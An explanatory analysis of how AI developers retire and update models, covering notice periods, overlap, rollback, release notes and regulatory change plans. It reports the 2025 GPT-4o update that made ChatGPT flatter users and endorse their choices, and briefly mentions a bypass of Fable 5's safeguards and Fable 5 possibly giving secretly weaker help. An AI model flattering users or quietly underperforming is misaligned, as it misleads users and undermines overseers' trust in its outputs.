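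### Notice before retirement

Notice gives customers time to compare the old model with its replacement while both still run.

| | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialized variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Rejected |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Rejected with an error |
| Google, developer API | 2 weeks for previews; none given for stable models in the model guide | Sometimes sent to a newer model |

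Actual notice periods do not always match the stated ones. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a general model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It gives no reason for the shorter period.

Anthropic now promises less notice before it retires a model. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* offered at least six months, while the current version offers 60 days, which is exactly what Opus 4.5 is getting. Anthropic still gives each new model a date, usually a year after launch, before which it does not expect to retire it.

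Whether 60 days is enough depends on how fast the customer can label. An office that labels 50 letters a day needs eight working days to produce the 384 labels required to measure accuracy to within 3 points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,460 labels, or 69 working days, but 60 calendar days include only about 43 working days. A lender that has to wait a year to learn whether a loan was repaid can't get new outcomes in time, so it would have to rescore old applications with the new model.

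The recommended replacement may also change during the notice period. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a version of OpenAI's retirement table that listed GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. The table now lists GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer who began testing early may have to test again.

Customers with fine-tuned models lose more than others when a model is retired. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model, and from January 6, 2027, it will no longer accept new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its model on January 14 and won't be able to use the platform to repeat the training on a successor.

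Notice also helps little when a customer has no acceptable replacement. A post on Google's cloud forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, came from a company that had to keep its data processing in Canada. The company found no newer Gemini model there, and Google's email and documentation gave different October dates for the change. Google Cloud added Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on November 9.

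Some customers take avoidable risks. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a company describes using a preview model as the core decision criterion of a production system and fearing even minor changes in its output. Google retired that preview from the developer API 18 days after announcing the retirement date.

### Running both versions, and what happens afterwards

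The useful period for comparing two versions is when both are available, which may be longer or shorter than the notice period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, overlapped for 63 days. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash overlapped on Google's developer API for 36 days. During an overlap, a customer can send the same letters to both models, or move a small share of its traffic first and label the results. The customer pays for the extra calls, and the developer pays to keep the old model running.

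Once the overlap ends, an error is safer for users of a signal than silent rerouting. An error stops the office's sorting, which is disruptive, but it also keeps the office from applying its old threshold to the new model's scores. Google's rerouting suits applications where any reasonable answer will do. The difference matters for users of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose requests have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's notices. In September, Google had said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice".

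A developer could let each customer choose, in account settings, whether requests to a retired model name fail or are redirected. If the service reports the model name in each response, customers can protect themselves by checking it and not applying a threshold to a model they have not tested.

### Gradual rollout and rollback

In a gradual rollout, the developer gives an update to a small share of users and watches for problems. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers a day with 90% confidence, and an update lowers their accuracy from 90% to 82%. Releasing the update to all users adds 8,000 wrong answers a day, while releasing it to 5% of users adds 400.

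But the developer has to notice the problem, and it rarely learns whether the answers a customer received were right. Complaints and user ratings are poor substitutes. During a gradual rollout, one name also refers to two versions at the same time. When Mistral moved accounts to its new service in stages, two users could have received quite different confidence for the same judgment on the same day. A version number in every response would at least let them see why.

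Rollback limits the damage from a bad update if the old version is still ready to run, but it can't restore everything. People's trust may stay low after a signal becomes reliable again, and customers who have already adapted to the new version face a second change. Conversations in progress can also lose information. For example, if a customer moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's API drops the newer model's reasoning, and the request still succeeds.

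### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI carried out the best-known rollback of a language model in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse whatever they said. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* repeats an example from CNN in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and the model replied that it was proud of them.

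On May 2, 2025, OpenAI published its own account of what had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI completed the release on April 25. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

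Several kinds of test had missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for flattery.

The user trials could hardly have caught this, because people often like a model that agrees with them. Before the update, the model's approval of a user's plan was at least some evidence that the plan was sound. Afterward, it was close to worthless as evidence, even though the user might have enjoyed the conversation more.

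OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including those of reliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, along with their known limitations. These promises address the failure well, but OpenAI did not promise to measure whether stated confidence still matches accuracy. Developers who test only for the last failure may miss later changes in what a model's confidence or refusals mean.

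### What release notes leave out

Developers already document in detail the changes that break software. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed five ways code written for Sonnet 5 could fail. But the notes for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 give no refusal rates and no figures on how accurate the models' stated confidence is.

A careful reader can still find hints, but they aren't enough for a customer to set a threshold. Haiku 5.5 reasons before it answers by default, and the earlier comparisons of chat and reasoning models suggest that this could change its confidence on hard questions. In its notes for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google mentions complaints that the previous model was too wordy. Shorter replies may lower readers' trust even if the answers are just as accurate.

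System cards give refusal rates, but Anthropic's exclude many refusals made by separate classifiers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine launch reports and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI advises customers who are migrating to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost", so customers have to think of checking refusals and confidence themselves.

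A useful notice could be short. The following specimen concerns an invented update, and all its figures are invented.

**Specimen notice: Example-2 replaces Example-1 on March 1. Both remain available until September 1.**

*Stated confidence, measured on 20,000 English document-sorting questions with the same prompt:*

| Stated confidence | Example-1: share of answers (share right) | Example-2: share of answers (share right) |
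|---|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | 20% (97%) | 35% (94%) |
| 90% to 94% | 25% (92%) | 30% (86%) |
| 80% to 89% | 25% (83%) | 20% (78%) |
| Below 80% | 30% (62%) | 15% (62%) |

*Refusals, measured on 5,000 requests of each type, including refusals by safety classifiers:*

| Type of request | Example-1 | Example-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless medical questions refused | 4% | 1% |
| Other harmless questions refused | 0.5% | 0.3% |
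| Harmful requests fully answered | 2% | 3% |
| Restricted topics partly answered | 10% | 45% |

*Noise: between two runs of Example-1, 3% of answers moved to another confidence band. Safety classifier: version 7 becomes version 8. Not tested: other languages, images, handwritten text.*

Overall accuracy rises from about 82% to 84%. If an office's letters resembled the test questions and it accepted answers at 90% confidence or above, it would let through 260 errors per 10,000 letters with Example-1 and 630 with Example-2. Raising the threshold to 95% reduces Example-2's errors to 210, but clerks must then read 65% of the letters instead of 55%. The notice gives the office a reason to test the 90% to 94% band first and shows that its handwritten letters need a separate test.

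The developer already has both models and probably most of the test data, so producing such a notice would cost little more than running the questions several times. The larger cost is potential lost sales, because the figures show customers where the new product is worse. The figures also cover only the developer's test questions, so customers would still have to check their own traffic.

### Reason codes and conversion tables

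Machine-readable reason codes, such as Anthropic's refusal categories, prevent a different failure, in which software treats every refusal or interruption the same way. In October 2026, Anthropic also added fields that let a platform see whether Anthropic has restricted or banned one of the platform's customers. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in the model information that software can request, so a program can warn its owner before a model is shut down.

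A refusal code shows which rule applied, but not how often the rule is right. Anthropic's release notes give no such rates for its refusal categories. Adding the classifier's version number to each refusal would let customers tell refusals issued before a change from those issued after it.

A developer could publish a table that converts the old model's scores to the new model's. Even a few rows could have spared customers much of the trial and error when OpenAI replaced its moderation model in 2024. The developer needs only to score one large sample with both models to make such a table, but none of the notices described here includes one.

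The table should show ranges as well as averages. If messages with an old score of 0.50 now mostly score between 0.97 and 0.99, a customer can convert the threshold with little risk. If they score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.99, the update has reordered the messages, as Gemma 4 did with research proposals, and the customer needs labeled outcomes to set a new threshold.

### Changes declared in advance

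Makers of some regulated products have to say beforehand what they will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices include a predetermined change control plan when they apply for authorization. For software that uses AI, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

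For example, the maker of a program that flags suspicious chest X-rays could declare that it will retrain the program on images from new scanners and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of tumors and raises no more false alarms than before. Hospitals would then have some assurance about what a flag means after the update.

The EU AI Act has a narrower rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. High-risk systems include certain ones used in hiring, education or credit decisions, and they must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. As Usama and Qadir note, when a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance in that assessment do not trigger a new one. The provider must also describe these changes in the technical documentation.

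Neither rule covers an ordinary update to a general chatbot. They apply to medical devices and high-risk systems, whose makers may have built them on a language model that another company controls. The maker can promise to test any replacement before using it, but the other company may retire the old model within a year. Under Anthropic's policy, the maker might have 60 days to complete a test that its plan requires.

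Both rules depend on evidence that a change stayed within its declaration, which leakage certificates could partly supply, though not yet for open-ended chat.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, the article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a wider system for general-purpose models. Its recommendations are its authors' views, not OECD policy. Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a full risk assessment. Minor performance improvements would need a simpler assessment or none, and the system would encourage developers to release safety improvements. The article also recommends standard public documentation for every change and monitoring of how updates affect behavior over time.

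The supporting analysis classified 61.1% of the updates it examined as potentially raising systemic risk, partly because it counted new features and wider availability as sources of risk. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. These figures describe what developers announced between October 2023 and January 2025 and do not measure how many updates caused harm.

Sorting updates by their purpose would work in many cases but could miss changes in what a model's confidence and refusals mean. A developer might have described the GPT-4o update as a minor improvement. The new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 improved safety, but it also made a refusal weaker evidence of danger. Documenting every change, as recommended, would help more, provided that the documentation covered confidence and refusals as well as new features.

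### Objections to promising stability

Some safety fixes cannot wait for a notice period. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a promise of 60 days' notice would have left the gap open for that long. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance is therefore reasonable. The developer can still tell customers on the day of the change which refusal category it affects and whether to expect more mistaken refusals, then publish the rates once it has measured them. Customers can then suspend automatic rules, such as one that closes accounts after three refusals, until the developer publishes the rates.

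Publishing exact thresholds, examples of requests that barely pass, or failure rates for narrow topics could help people evade safeguards by showing them where to try. Customers can do without most of this detail, but they need to know how often each broad category of refusal is mistaken and whether that has changed. A developer could share more sensitive figures privately with verified customers. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Anthropic found when researchers learned that Fable 5 might secretly give them weaker help. Still, for some topics even a broad failure rate may reveal too much, so the developer would have to give only the direction of the change.

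Cost is a stronger objection to keeping old versions available. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Computers reserved for a little-used model can't serve a popular one, and Google cited capacity as its reason for limiting Gemini 2.5 to existing users. If developers had to keep every version running for many years, they might charge more or release fewer improvements.

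Vendors have cheaper options than keeping an old model in full service. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, has kept Opus 3 available after its retirement, and lets researchers apply for access to Opus 4.1. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity in some cases after a model's shutdown. Preserved weights alone don't help a customer who can't run them, and paid capacity may be too expensive for a small office.

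A customer who wants to reset a threshold needs the old model to score only a few thousand stored items, and can usually wait a day for the results. A developer could load a retired model once a month to process such requests in batches. Google Cloud already sells delayed processing on current models at half price, with a 24-hour target, because it can run those jobs when demand is low. No company described here offers this for retired models, so customers have to save the old model's scores before it is retired.
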